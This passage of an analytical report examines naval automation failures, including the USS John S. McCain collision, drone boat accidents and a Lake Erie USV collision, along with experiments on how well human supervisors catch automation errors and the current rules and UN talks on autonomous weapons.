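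Anduril called the loss operationally minor. According to Naval Technology, the company told reporters that the Dive-LD is "attritable", meaning that its designers expect to lose some vehicles in dangerous places. Accepting such losses is reasonable for an uncrewed vehicle, since sending a crewed minesweeper into the same waters would put lives at risk. But the owner loses more than the price of the vehicle if an opponent can examine its sensors and any data still on board. As under an ice shelf, the owner may be unable to reach a vehicle that stops or floats up in hostile waters.

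## Loss of steering control in crewed and uncrewed vessels

Operators often cannot reach an uncrewed undersea vehicle when something goes wrong, but crews can also lose control of steering while on board. On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned left into the path of a tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died in the collision. The ship had 14 people on its bridge and a working rudder. One of the crew had accidentally transferred steering to another console, and the crew believed it had failed.

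This was mode confusion, in which an operator is wrong about which station or program controls a machine, or about the setting it is in. The machine still responds to its controls, but the operator is using the wrong ones. In a software failure, a program crashes or violates its specification, and changing consoles may not help. With absent monitoring, nobody is watching closely enough to notice a danger, whoever has control.

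The cruiser USS Yorktown had a software failure in September 1997. In the usual account, a sailor typed a zero into a database, a program tried to divide by it, and the resulting errors spread through the ship's network and stopped its engines for more than two hours. In some retellings, a tug also had to bring the ship home, but the Navy denied this. Unlike the McCain's crew, who only had to find out which console was steering, the Yorktown's crew were right that the ship was not responding and had to restore the network.

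### How the McCain's crew lost track of the steering

The McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC before dawn. The McCain's crew could steer from five places, using a control system that dated from 2016. The helmsman normally steered from the helm, and a second sailor could work the throttles from the lee helm, another bridge console. Aft steering was an emergency backup.

The most common steering setting on the USS John S McCain was a computer-assisted mode. At 4.36 a.m. the captain ordered the crew to switch to backup manual mode, which bypasses the steering computer. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), Singapore's official report, explains that in this mode any station could take control without permission from the station that had it.

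At about 5.19 the captain saw the helmsman struggling to hold the course against a current while adjusting the speed, so he ordered the lee helmsman to take over the throttles. During the transfer, a sailor also moved the steering to the lee helm. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded, in findings reprinted by PassageMaker, that someone at the lee helm had probably done this without any action at the helm.

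The times, courses and speeds below come from the Singapore report. The course figure falls as the ship turns left.

| Time | Course and speed | Station controlling the rudder | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5:20:00 | About 230°, 20 knots | Helm | The crew begins to transfer the throttles |
| 5:20:40 | Not given | Lee helm | Steering moves too, and nobody notices |
| 5:21:00 | 228°, 20 knots | Lee helm | The helmsman reports a loss of steering |
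| 5:22:00 | 216°, 18.6 knots | Probably still the lee helm | The captain orders 10 knots, and the ship turns faster |
| 5:23:00 | 194°, 15.8 knots | Aft steering | The tanker is 0.18 nautical miles away |
| 5:23:15 | Not given | Helm | The helmsman takes the steering back |
| 5:23:25 | 183°, 13.8 knots | Aft steering, soon afterwards | A steering test turns the rudder 33° to the left |
| 5:23:58 | Just after 177°, 11.8 knots | Aft steering | The tanker's bow hits the destroyer's left side |

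The helmsman had been holding the rudder slightly to the right to offset the current. According to Paradies (2019), who writes about accident analysis, the rudder returned to the centre when steering control was transferred, and the ship began to drift left.

The order to slow down then made the turn sharper. The lee helmsman moved one of the throttle sliders on his touchscreen without realising that the throttles for the two propellers were no longer "ganged", or linked, so only the left propeller slowed. About two minutes before the collision, the left shaft was turning at 66 revolutions a minute and the right one at 90, which pushed the bow further to the left.

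Official accounts differ on how the throttles became unlinked. The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* attributes this to sailors accidentally unlinking them during the transfer. The Singapore investigators concluded that the system unlinked the throttles whenever control moved between the two consoles, and the receiving operator had to link them again. If they are right, the system unlinked the throttles without a command to do so, and its design explains more of the accident than the Safety Command's account suggests.

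The NTSB criticised the touchscreen for giving the lee helmsman no "tactile feedback" (quoted in Schogol, 2019, *Navy putting physical throttles on destroyers*). A sailor holding two levers can feel that he has moved only one, and others can see the difference from across the room. On the McCain, the rest of the bridge team was not checking how the lee helmsman carried out his orders, so nobody corrected him.

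### The wrong emergency procedure

The helmsman quickly reported a steering failure, but he had misdiagnosed the problem, and the crew responded to a breakdown that had not happened. They alerted aft steering, and control passed back and forth between there and the bridge. The Singapore investigators thought these changes probably made the bridge team even less sure who was steering. None of the 14 people on the bridge checked whether the steering had failed.

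The NTSB concluded that if the crew had pressed the emergency override button on the bridge console when they first thought they had lost steering, they would have regained control and probably avoided the collision. Pressing it was the first step in the written procedure, according to Paradies. But the helmsman, who had already misjudged the fault, also wrongly thought the button would transfer control to aft steering.

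The override would have worked even if nobody knew which console had control of the steering. Like the accidental transfer, it takes control without any action at another station. A ship needs some way to do this because the station that has the steering may be damaged or unattended. The risk arises when such a transfer is easy to trigger by accident during a routine change of duties.

Backup manual mode was also less automated than the usual setting because it bypassed the steering computer. As with the Phalanx, the more manual mode did not make the crew safer. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* concluded that this mode removed a safeguard against accidental transfers of steering control.

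### What caused the collision

The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as a lack of effective Navy oversight, which left the crew with too little training and inadequate procedures. It lists backup manual mode as a contributing factor. The NTSB also found that the touchscreen design made the crew's errors more likely, but did not include this in its statement of probable cause. Some popular accounts, such as Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision*, give the touchscreens too much of the blame.

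Marketplace's *For US Navy destroyers old controls might be safer than new tech* (2019) wrongly reports that a helmsman who meant to slow the ship made a sharp right turn instead. The ship actually turned left, gradually at first, and it was the lee helmsman who was trying to slow it.

The evidence of poor training is strong. A U.S. Navy summary acknowledges that nobody on the bridge, including the captain and his deputy, was properly trained to use the console in a steering emergency. Several of the sailors were on loan from another ship with different controls. The Singapore report describes that ship as a destroyer, but the Naval Safety Command says the lee helmsman came from a cruiser. The written instructions on the bridge did not explain how to transfer control between stations.

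The captain had also postponed calling the larger, more specialised team that the Navy uses when approaching a port. He wanted to give the crew more rest, and overruled three officers who advised him to call it earlier. Better-qualified people at the consoles might have avoided the error or corrected it. His concern about rest was reasonable, though, because the NTSB found that the watch, and the lee helmsman in particular, was acutely fatigued.

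This is still an automation failure under the definition used for the earlier cases, because the system misled its crew even though it met its specification. Better training would probably have prevented this accident, but a control that lets one tired sailor take over the steering without noticing leaves little room for mistakes even with a well-trained crew.

The tanker's crew had little chance to make up for these errors. The McCain was not transmitting on the automatic identification system (AIS), which broadcasts a ship's identity and position, and its crew did not radio that it had lost steering. The tanker's master saw it turning and assumed that a warship could pass safely ahead of him. He began to slow only moments before the impact.

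The official accounts differ on some details. The Naval Safety Command puts the damage at more than $223 million, while the NTSB puts it at "over $100 million". The Naval Safety Command reports that neither ship tried to contact the other by radio, but the Singapore report, which draws on the tanker's recorder, says the tanker's master called the destroyer at about 5.21 and got no reply.

### The return to physical throttles

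The Navy surveyed its crews after the collision, and their most common request was for physical throttles. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who ran the Navy's ship programmes, admitted that the controls on this class of destroyer had become "overly complex". He said shipbuilders had much freedom in designing the bridge because no Navy specification covered it (USNI News, *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls*, 2019).

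The Navy planned to install the first set of levers on the destroyer USS Ramage in the summer of 2020. Schogol reports that the levers would supplement the touchscreens. Everyone on the bridge could see from the levers' positions whether the two propellers had different orders, and a lock could hold the levers together.

Physical throttles address the mismatched throttle settings but not the accidental transfer of steering, which came first. With them, the McCain would have turned more slowly and its crew would have had more time, but the helmsman would still have been turning a wheel that did nothing. Another change the Navy discussed in 2019 may help more with mode confusion. Rear Admiral Lorin Selby, the Navy's chief engineer, wanted information such as the ship's heading to appear in the same place on every screen. A sailor on loan from another ship would then have less to relearn, at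 least if both ships were of the same class.

### The 2025 drone boat accidents

Control of an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) may pass between a remote operator, the vessel's own systems and another company's software. An operator who is wrong about which of them has control cannot look across the bridge to check, as a sailor on a crewed ship could.

In August 2025 Reuters reported that two drone boats had collided the month before during a US Navy test off California. One, built by Saronic, stopped unexpectedly. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, the other, built by BlackSea Technologies, hit the stationary boat's right side, went over its deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage in which the moving boat hits a wave just before the impact and then appears to keep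 going.

A few weeks earlier, on 23 June, a support boat was towing another BlackSea craft when the craft suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water. Rescuers picked him up, and he declined medical attention.

Reuters had stronger evidence of what happened than of why. It obtained video of the collision, had two sources verify it, and matched the landscape and the boat's markings to other images. Four people described the towing accident. The explanation for both accidents came from one unnamed person with direct knowledge, who blamed a combination of software failures and human error and said communication had broken down between the boats' onboard systems and the external software meant to control them.

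The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on the accidents. The Pentagon did not answer questions about the cause, but a spokesperson described the tests as part of a "competitive and iterative approach". Two people told Reuters that the Defense Innovation Unit had indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the boats. L3Harris declined to discuss the contract and said it stood behind the safety of its product. Reuters did not report which software was running on the two boats that collided, so the pause does not show that L3Harris's software was at fault.

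The Saronic boat's stall fits the definition of a software failure if the officials on the scene diagnosed it correctly. The BlackSea boat is harder to classify because its sensors may have missed a low, motionless object, its collision avoidance may have been off, or a person may have been steering. Only the control logs could show which of these happened.

The towing accident may have involved mode confusion. According to The Maritime Executive, someone had sent "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The sender may have thought the boat would ignore commands while under tow, or that the command was going to a different boat. But the sender could also have just pressed the wrong button. In either case, a physical switch that cut off the engine during towing could have protected the captain without anyone having to know which program was in control.

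### A collision on Lake Erie

The fullest public investigation of a USV collision appears to be the NTSB's October 2026 report on a civilian craft. On 10 August 2024, a 45-foot pleasure boat ran into a 15.7-foot SeaTrac SP-48 that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) was using for research on Lake Erie. The USV jammed in one of the boat's propellers, and the two vessels had to travel to a marina still stuck together. One person had a minor injury. The USV, worth about $186,000, was a total loss.

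Schuler (2026) explains in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* that the uncrewed craft was in a setting called "adapted hold", in which it steered itself back whenever it drifted more than 150 feet from its set position. A remote pilot on shore monitored it only passively, which the NTSB judged insufficient for the conditions. The craft could not assess nearby traffic or move out of the way by itself, and the NTSB concluded that it effectively had no proper lookout.

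The craft was holding its position, as its operators intended, and nobody was watching closely enough to see the boat coming. Nothing in this account suggests mode confusion or a software failure.

Occasional checks are not enough, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a remote pilot can spot an approaching boat from one nautical mile away and looks at the screen every ten minutes. A boat travelling at 20 knots covers that mile in three minutes, so the pilot will see it before the collision only 30 per cent of the time. Looking every two minutes would catch every approach, with one to three minutes left to respond. The pilot would still need a means of responding, such as a horn, which the NOAA craft lacked.

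The craft would have been hard to see from the pleasure boat. Only about a foot of its hull showed above the water, and investigators thought the radar and AIS equipment usual on local pleasure boats would probably not detect it. WTOL's *NOAA claims ownership of watercraft found in Monroe County harbor* describes the craft as "previously unknown" when people found it lodged under the boat on Monday morning, two days after the collision.

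NOAA called the craft "remotely-piloted" and "semi-autonomous" in a statement to the station. Both terms could be accurate, but the public could not tell from them that the pilot was only watching passively or that the craft could not avoid traffic.

### What carries over to military craft

The NTSB's finding about monitoring applies most directly to military USVs. An operator has little to do while a naval craft holds its position and waits for orders, and can easily look away. Of the NTSB's six recommendations, the one most clearly useful to militaries is that NOAA should match its monitoring to a craft's autonomy, surroundings and mode.

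The finding about visibility applies only in part. A navy may want a small craft to be hard to detect in wartime, but in peacetime the same design endangers yachts and fishing boats. The US Navy accepted a similar argument for crewed ships after the McCain collision, when it ordered them to switch on AIS, particularly in busy waters.

The NOAA craft's inability to avoid traffic is weaker evidence about naval USVs, because many of them have sensors and software for that purpose. How reliably this equipment works is an open question. The collision off California suggests that it failed or was not in use at least once, but one collision is not enough to estimate a failure rate. The BlackSea craft is also designed to operate at high speed, which leaves a supervisor less time to intervene.

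### Control after the loss of the controlling ship

On 14 October 2026 the acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, announced that the carrier strike group led by the USS Theodore Roosevelt had deployed with an uncrewed surface vessel (USV), the first strike group to do so. Some news reports, including Naval Today's *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (2026), carried photographs of the Seahawk, a prototype USV. But a month later, Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* reported that the Navy had not disclosed which vessel it had sent or what the vessel was carrying.

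Shephard also raises the question of what happens to such a craft if an enemy sinks the ship controlling it. The craft's software could not easily tell that the ship had sunk, because it would also stop receiving signals if an enemy jammed the radio or the ship stopped transmitting to hide its position. Engineers therefore have to program one response to lost contact, whatever the cause. An undersea vehicle has a similar problem, but its designers expect it to be out of contact for most of a mission.

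The craft could stop, but other vessels might then run into it, as in the California test, or an enemy could pick it up, as Iran did with the Dive-LD. It could sail to an agreed meeting point, which is safer only if it can avoid traffic without supervision. Continuing the mission may be reasonable for a craft that only carries sensors, especially if the loss of contact is likely to be brief.

Another ship could take over, but this would raise the McCain's problem on a larger scale. If the controlling ship must agree to a transfer, no other ship can take over once it has sunk. If any ship can take control without asking, two crews may both believe they have it, or each may assume the other does. One solution would be for control to expire unless the controlling ship keeps renewing it, and then pass to the next ship on a list that every crew has agreed on beforehand.

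The Navy would still have to choose how long the craft should wait before transferring control. At 20 knots, a craft that waits one minute travels a third of a nautical mile with nobody in control. A shorter wait reduces that distance but makes a brief loss of signal more likely to trigger an unnecessary transfer. The original crew may then still think it is in charge.

The choice would be more serious if the craft were armed, which Cao appeared to have in mind when he said, "Imagine having more guns out there." A broken link prevents the craft from firing if a human is in the loop, but with a human on the loop it could still fire and nobody could stop it, unless its software disables the weapon when contact is lost.

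## Whether human supervisors catch automation errors

Sailors who can halt a drone boat or reject a missile launch must still notice a mistake in time to prevent it. The naval accidents don't show how often supervisors do this, but researchers can plant errors in experiments and count the ones people catch. Such studies suggest that people catch many errors but miss a substantial share, and that they do better when they can tell which of the system's advice to doubt.

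### How supervision fails at a sonar console

Imagine a sonar operator in a submarine whose software tracks the surrounding vessels and labels each one.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An operator might accept the software's label of "trawler" for a contact even though the display shows a frequency that trawlers do not produce, or ignore a faint line on the display because the software has raised no alert. Researchers call accepting wrong output "misuse" and rejecting correct output "disuse".

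Situation awareness is perceiving what is nearby, understanding what it means and projecting what it will do next, according to the standard definition quoted in *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* (Hinss, Brock and Roy, 2022). An operator who has lost this awareness might see six contacts on the screen without realising that one has turned towards the submarine. This can happen even when every label is right, if the operator has left the software to follow the contacts.

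Return-to-manual performance is how well a person does a task after the automation that was doing it stops. If a sonar operator's tracking software crashed, the operator would have to work out each vessel's course by hand. A researcher could count how many vessels the operator lost and time how long it took to find the rest.

These problems can occur separately or together. An operator who has followed every contact closely may still plot them slowly for lack of practice. Hinss and colleagues cite a case in which the problems occurred together. The crew of the passenger ship Royal Majesty relied on automatic navigation for about 24 hours without noticing that the ship was off course, and it ran aground. Nobody died, but the accident cost more than $7 million.

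### Taking over in a simulated submarine

Shayne Loft's research group at the University of Western Australia has studied these problems with a simulated submarine display. Participants, mostly students, monitor nearby vessels, classify each one and mark when it comes closest to the submarine. The researchers vary the degree of automation, or how much of the work the software does, from gathering information to carrying out a decision.

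Chen, Visser and colleagues (2017), in *Optimizing the Balance Between Task Automation and Human Manual Control in Simulated Submarine Track Management*, tested software that gathered and analysed information but left the decisions to the participant. When it ran continuously, participants performed better and reported a lower workload than people without it, but they were less aware of the situation. Letting participants switch it on and off brought smaller benefits and still reduced awareness. When the software switched itself on and off based on how busy the task was, their awareness fell and they gained no benefit.

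When the software stopped, people with poorer awareness did not do significantly worse than people who had worked by hand throughout. However, participants using any of these kinds of automation did worse on a separate manual task that required similar information.

*The Benefits and Costs of Low and High Degree of Automation* (Tatasciore, Bowden and colleagues, 2020) compared software that only analysed information with software that recommended decisions. Recommendations improved performance and reduced workload more than analysis alone did. Late in the task, the researchers either removed the software or made it give wrong advice. Participants coped in both cases, and those who had received recommendations recovered as well as those who had received only analysis.

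*Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022), a later experiment by the same group, did find that people were less likely to notice the software's mistakes when it entered vessel classifications itself than when it only recommended them. Just after the failure, participants whose software had entered the classifications also classified vessels less accurately than those who had never had automation.

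A human is in the loop when automation makes recommendations, but only on the loop, as a supervisor, when it makes entries automatically. Participants on the loop could still do the task by hand, but they were worse at recognising that they needed to. More practice at manual tracking would do little to improve that recognition.

A larger experiment in simulated air traffic control also found slower recovery. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) assigned 204 students to one of two systems. One highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether to move one of them. The other moved an aircraft automatically. Both systems handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed the same six. Students with the second system took longer to resolve those six.

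When the students felt busier or more tired than usual, they also resolved fewer of the conflicts that the automation missed. They resolved more when they trusted the automation more than usual, although an earlier experiment by the same research group had found that rising trust slowed people down. A navy therefore could not treat high trust alone as a warning that an operator has stopped checking.

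### Advice that signals its own doubts

Trust is useful if it rises and falls with the quality of the advice. Carter, Loft and Visser tested how to achieve this in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (2023). They recruited 98 students and included 93 in the analysis. Each student viewed 96 ships through a simulated submarine periscope. A program called SAM reported each ship's type (warship or merchant vessel) and heading. The student accepted this or entered a different answer, and then learned whether the answer was right.

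SAM was right about half the ships overall. It was right about every ship in clear weather, half of those in haze and none in fog. The researchers told all the students beforehand that SAM worked well in clear conditions and struggled in haze and especially in fog, but didn't say how often it was wrong.

One group heard SAM speak in a monotone, and another heard rising and falling tones unrelated to accuracy. For a third group, SAM used a falling tone for correct information and a rising, questioning tone for whichever item was wrong, the type of ship or its heading. Within each group, some students saw a humanoid robot on the screen and others saw a camera lens.

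Carter and colleagues measured how well the students told right advice from wrong, using the statistic called *d* in the torpedo-alarm example. Students who heard the meaningful tones scored 4.54, against 2.06 for the monotone and 2.16 for the random tones. For someone equally good at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, these scores correspond to about 99 per cent correct decisions with the meaningful tones and about 85 per cent with the other two. The robot's face made no detectable difference.

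Explanations therefore helped when they indicated how far to trust each answer. SAM never gave a reason for its classifications, and sounding more human helped only when the tone carried information.

General knowledge of SAM's weaknesses may explain much of the other two groups' scores. A student who accepted all advice in clear weather, rejected all of it in fog and guessed in haze would score about 1.93, close to their results. SAM's accuracy at different ranges implies that in haze it was always right about near ships and always wrong about distant ones. A student who also learned this pattern could have judged every answer correctly without the voice. Yet neither group clearly improved over the 96 ships, even with feedback after each one.

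The 99 per cent figure is probably close to the best such a signal could achieve, because SAM's tone was never wrong. A real sonar classifier can assign a high probability to a wrong answer, and a tone indicating high confidence would then make the error harder to catch. Sonar operators also rarely learn the right answer immediately. On the Gettysburg, a simple warning about missing identification replies could have served the same purpose as the tone.

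Designers can also show operators why the software reached its answer or what it expects to happen next, which researchers call transparency. Experiments on tasks such as supervising uncrewed vehicles suggest that transparency can improve operators' awareness and help them recover from failures. An operator with six seconds to decide on a Phalanx engagement would have no time to read an explanation, but an analyst reviewing a mine-hunting survey might have enough.

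### Tired analysts and cued targets

Students looking through a simulated periscope differ from military analysts in training and in what they expect to find. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) studied 41 active-duty personnel with formal training in undersea threat detection, the search for mines and similar objects in sonar images of the seabed. They excluded five people because they could not confirm that those five had stayed awake throughout.

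Each analyst searched four sets of images over about 24 hours without sleep, at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12.30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. Each set contained five objects of the main target type and five of other types. In three sessions, software circled possible targets, and the analyst accepted or rejected each cue. In the other, which was one of the two daytime sessions, the analyst worked without cues. The software missed some real targets and circled some harmless objects. Its error rates are secret but resembled those of fielded systems.

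| Measure | Rested, no cues | Rested, with cues | 12.30 a.m., with cues | 7 a.m. next day, with cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets found | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| Wrong cues accepted | – | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Correct cues rejected | – | 21.7% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| Average time, minutes | 89 | 103 | 84 | 73 |
| Match between confidence and accuracy | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

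The researchers had expected the cues to help, but rested analysts found almost the same share of targets with and without them. Performance with cues then held steady through the night. Nobody worked without cues at night, so the study cannot show whether the cues protected tired analysts. The night sessions were also each analyst's third and fourth attempts, so practice may have hidden some of the effect of fatigue.

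Rested analysts rejected nearly three-quarters of the wrong cues, but also more than a fifth of the correct ones. Suppose the software circles ten real targets and 40 harmless objects. At those rates, the analyst would accept about eight real targets and 11 harmless objects. Real targets would make up 42 per cent of the accepted cues, compared with 20 per cent of all the cues, but the analyst would have discarded about two real targets.

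Accepting a wrong cue is not always automation bias. The analysts' overall false-alarm rate was about the same with and without cues, so they might have misidentified some of the circled objects even without the cues.

Fatigue had a clearer effect on the analysts' judgement of their own work. The last row of the table is roughly the chance that an analyst gave more confidence to a correct detection than to a false alarm, where 0.5 would mean that confidence carried no information. This chance fell from 0.75 to 0.70, mainly because tired analysts became more confident in their false alarms. They also trusted the software less, although its accuracy had not changed. Commanders use the confidence ratings to decide what to send to inspect or destroy an object. They could send a diver to a rock without realising that the analyst was tired, because the number of targets found would not have dropped.

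### The lumberjack dispute

Researchers disagree about whether more automation generally makes failures harder to handle. In a 2014 meta-analysis, which combined the results of earlier studies, Onnasch and colleagues proposed the "lumberjack effect," named for the idea that taller trees fall harder. Under this hypothesis, more automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works, but leaves people less aware and less able to cope when it fails.

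One meta-analysis combined 18 studies by ranking the degrees of automation in each and correlating those ranks with the results. A correlation of 1 would mean that more automation always went with a higher score, and −1 that it always went with a lower one. The average correlation was 0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for return-to-manual performance and −0.29 for situation awareness. Return-to-manual performance got worse with more automation in five of the nine studies that measured it.

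The pattern looked much stronger in six studies comparing software that analyses information with software that chooses an action, where the correlation with return-to-manual performance was about −0.90. However, only two of those studies measured that performance, so the figure is weak support for a general rule.

Jamieson and Skraaning objected in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the evidence came mostly from students doing simple tasks. Only four of the 18 studies used other participants, such as airline pilots, air traffic controllers and military personnel. Three of those four measured situation awareness, and none found that it fell as automation increased. Of the four, only the study of controllers measured return-to-manual performance, and it found no effect.

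*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reported a test in which licensed nuclear power crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator with different degrees of automation. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation. Workload and performance during failures did not change as the lumberjack effect predicts.

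Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, several of whom co-wrote the meta-analysis, pointed out in their reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, that the software guiding the crews never failed. The fault was in the plant, where a valve did not close, and reliable software might well help people manage that. They also criticised the measure of awareness because it asked operators which readings were important but not what the readings were, so it did not test whether they knew, for example, that a valve was open.

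Wickens and colleagues added that the experiment's eight crews were perhaps too few to detect a real difference. A comparison between two conditions with so few crews would usually miss all but a very large effect. The operators reported more problems with being "out of the loop" as automation increased, though people can misjudge their own performance.

The reply is persuasive for cases in which automation gives wrong advice. A submarine crew whose software labels a warship as a trawler faces a different problem from a nuclear crew with a stuck valve and correct instructions. The nuclear result is still relevant to naval cases in which the software works but the machinery breaks, such as an engine fault on a ship under automatic steering. It also shows that more automation does not necessarily reduce every kind of awareness. Wickens and colleagues themselves consider it an open question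 whether the effect is relevant to complex work.

Even if the lumberjack effect holds for naval crews, more automation could still be safer. Suppose that software mislabels ten contacts in 100 and a watchful operator catches eight of the errors, so two remain. Better software might mislabel only one contact in 100. Even if a less watchful operator caught only 30 per cent of those errors, an average of 0.7 per 100 contacts would remain.

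That advantage can disappear when conditions change. If the ship enters unfamiliar waters and the better software also mislabels ten contacts in 100, the less watchful operator misses seven errors. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of transparency research, uses the term "automation conundrum" for the underlying problem, in which supervisors become less likely to notice critical information and intervene effectively as automation becomes more reliable.

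### From student laboratories to trained crews

Experiments on students may exaggerate how badly people recover from automation failures. The students learn a task in an hour or two, whereas a sonar operator may have done it by hand for years. A crew can also share the work, and has sensors and procedures that a student lacks. Trained people can add to what software detects, as the acoustics specialists did for the carriers' torpedo alarm.

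The same experiments may underestimate how often people overlook a failure. In the air traffic study, the automation missed one conflict in five, and students who had seen it fail had reason to keep looking. A naval operator might work with a system for months without seeing a serious error. Students in an experiment also expect something to happen, as the crews in the torpedo tests did.

Trained people still miss errors. In the fatigue study, analysts trained in the task accepted about a quarter of the wrong cues. On the Vincennes, an experienced air-defence officer passed on a false report of a dive without checking the altitude in front of him. These cases make it unlikely that experience alone is enough, but they involve different tasks and errors, so they cannot be used to estimate a miss rate for trained crews.

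Students in the periscope study did far better with a reliable signal of when to doubt the advice, and experts probably need one too. Experts may know more about when a system fails, but they cannot use a warning that never reaches them, as the Gettysburg's shared false picture showed. The students' exact scores and recovery times are much less likely to apply to experts.

A better test would put trained naval crews in a realistic simulator for long, uneventful watches and introduce a single error without warning. Each crew could be surprised only once, so such experiments are expensive. If all eight crews in an experiment caught the error, the true miss rate could still be as high as 31 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. To bring that limit below 5 per cent, about 60 crews would all have to catch the error.

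## What the failures imply for rules on human oversight

The experiments suggest that supervisors catch more errors when they know which of a machine's outputs to doubt. Most rules on automated weapons require human judgement or control, but few specify what a supervisor needs to exercise it. The oldest rule for naval weapons does not rely on supervisors.

### The rules in force

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 covers weapons that nobody can call back. A party may lay unanchored contact mines, which explode when a hull touches them, only if they become harmless within an hour of leaving its control. Anchored contact mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes when they miss. Read literally, the mine rules do not cover modern mines that respond to sound or magnetism. The convention applies only in wars where every belligerent is a party to it.

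The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, usually called Directive 3000.09, sets American policy. The provisions described here come from the January 2023 version. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, so some of the wording may have changed since early September.

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of judgement suits every weapon.

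The Pentagon recognises three levels of autonomy in weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon selects targets itself, but a person can stop it. A weapon at the third level selects and attacks targets without such supervision. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates the first level with a human in the loop and the second with a human on the loop.

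The directive is more specific about the machines. A weapon must work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask for new instructions. Its displays must give trained operators clear feedback on the system's status. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. They don't have to review supervised weapons, such as the Phalanx, that defend crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks.

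The directive does not cover mines or unarmed platforms, so an unarmed drone boat can run into a yacht without violating the directive. The exclusion of mines is also odd, because it exempts a torpedo moored inside a casing, like the CAPTOR, but not a mobile underwater vehicle with the same torpedo and software.

### The United Nations talks

Governments discuss international rules on autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. On 4 September 2026, its expert group agreed by consensus on elements of a possible agreement. The group's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon covers weapons and technical components that together can identify, select and attack a target, causing loss of life, without an operator intervening.

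According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the group's chair said that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. An Aegis cruiser could therefore count as an autonomous weapon even if its crew approves every launch by hand. The chair also distinguished between a particular formation that the attackers have chosen and a class of targets within which the weapon chooses. The definition covers weapons that choose within a class.

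Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari argues that the looser final wording could cover any sensor that can feed data to a weapon. Governments might then have to review the legality of such sensors, and he finds it unclear whether they intended this. The wide reading has an advantage for naval systems because a review of the missile alone would have missed the faults on the Gettysburg, where the missiles worked but the identification system and data networks did not work properly.

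The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, shows how detailed the rules might become. Under the draft, governments would limit the types of target a weapon may attack, the area and time in which it operates, and the number of attacks it makes by itself. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, supported a later draft in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It particularly wanted governments to keep the requirement for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments".

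The ICRC also objected that the draft no longer restricted autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as warships and missiles. A bus carrying soldiers in the morning may carry civilians by the afternoon, whereas a warship is very unlikely to change status between the order and the attack. The restriction would therefore suit war at sea better than war on land, provided the weapon can recognise a warship.

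The group cut more from the text before adopting it. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria's delegate complained of deleted paragraphs and of major changes that a few governments had proposed at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting. Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control.

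The review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a commitment to binding rules. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook, but the convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. Activists blamed military powers such as Russia and the United States for the weaker result.

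### Changes to American weapons testing

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff cuts at DOT&E, the test office whose reports document the problems with the torpedo alarm and the Remote Minehunting System. The order left it with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. Hegseth argued that some of its work was redundant and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The office now has fewer people to watch tests and question a programme's own figures, though it can still write accurate reports.

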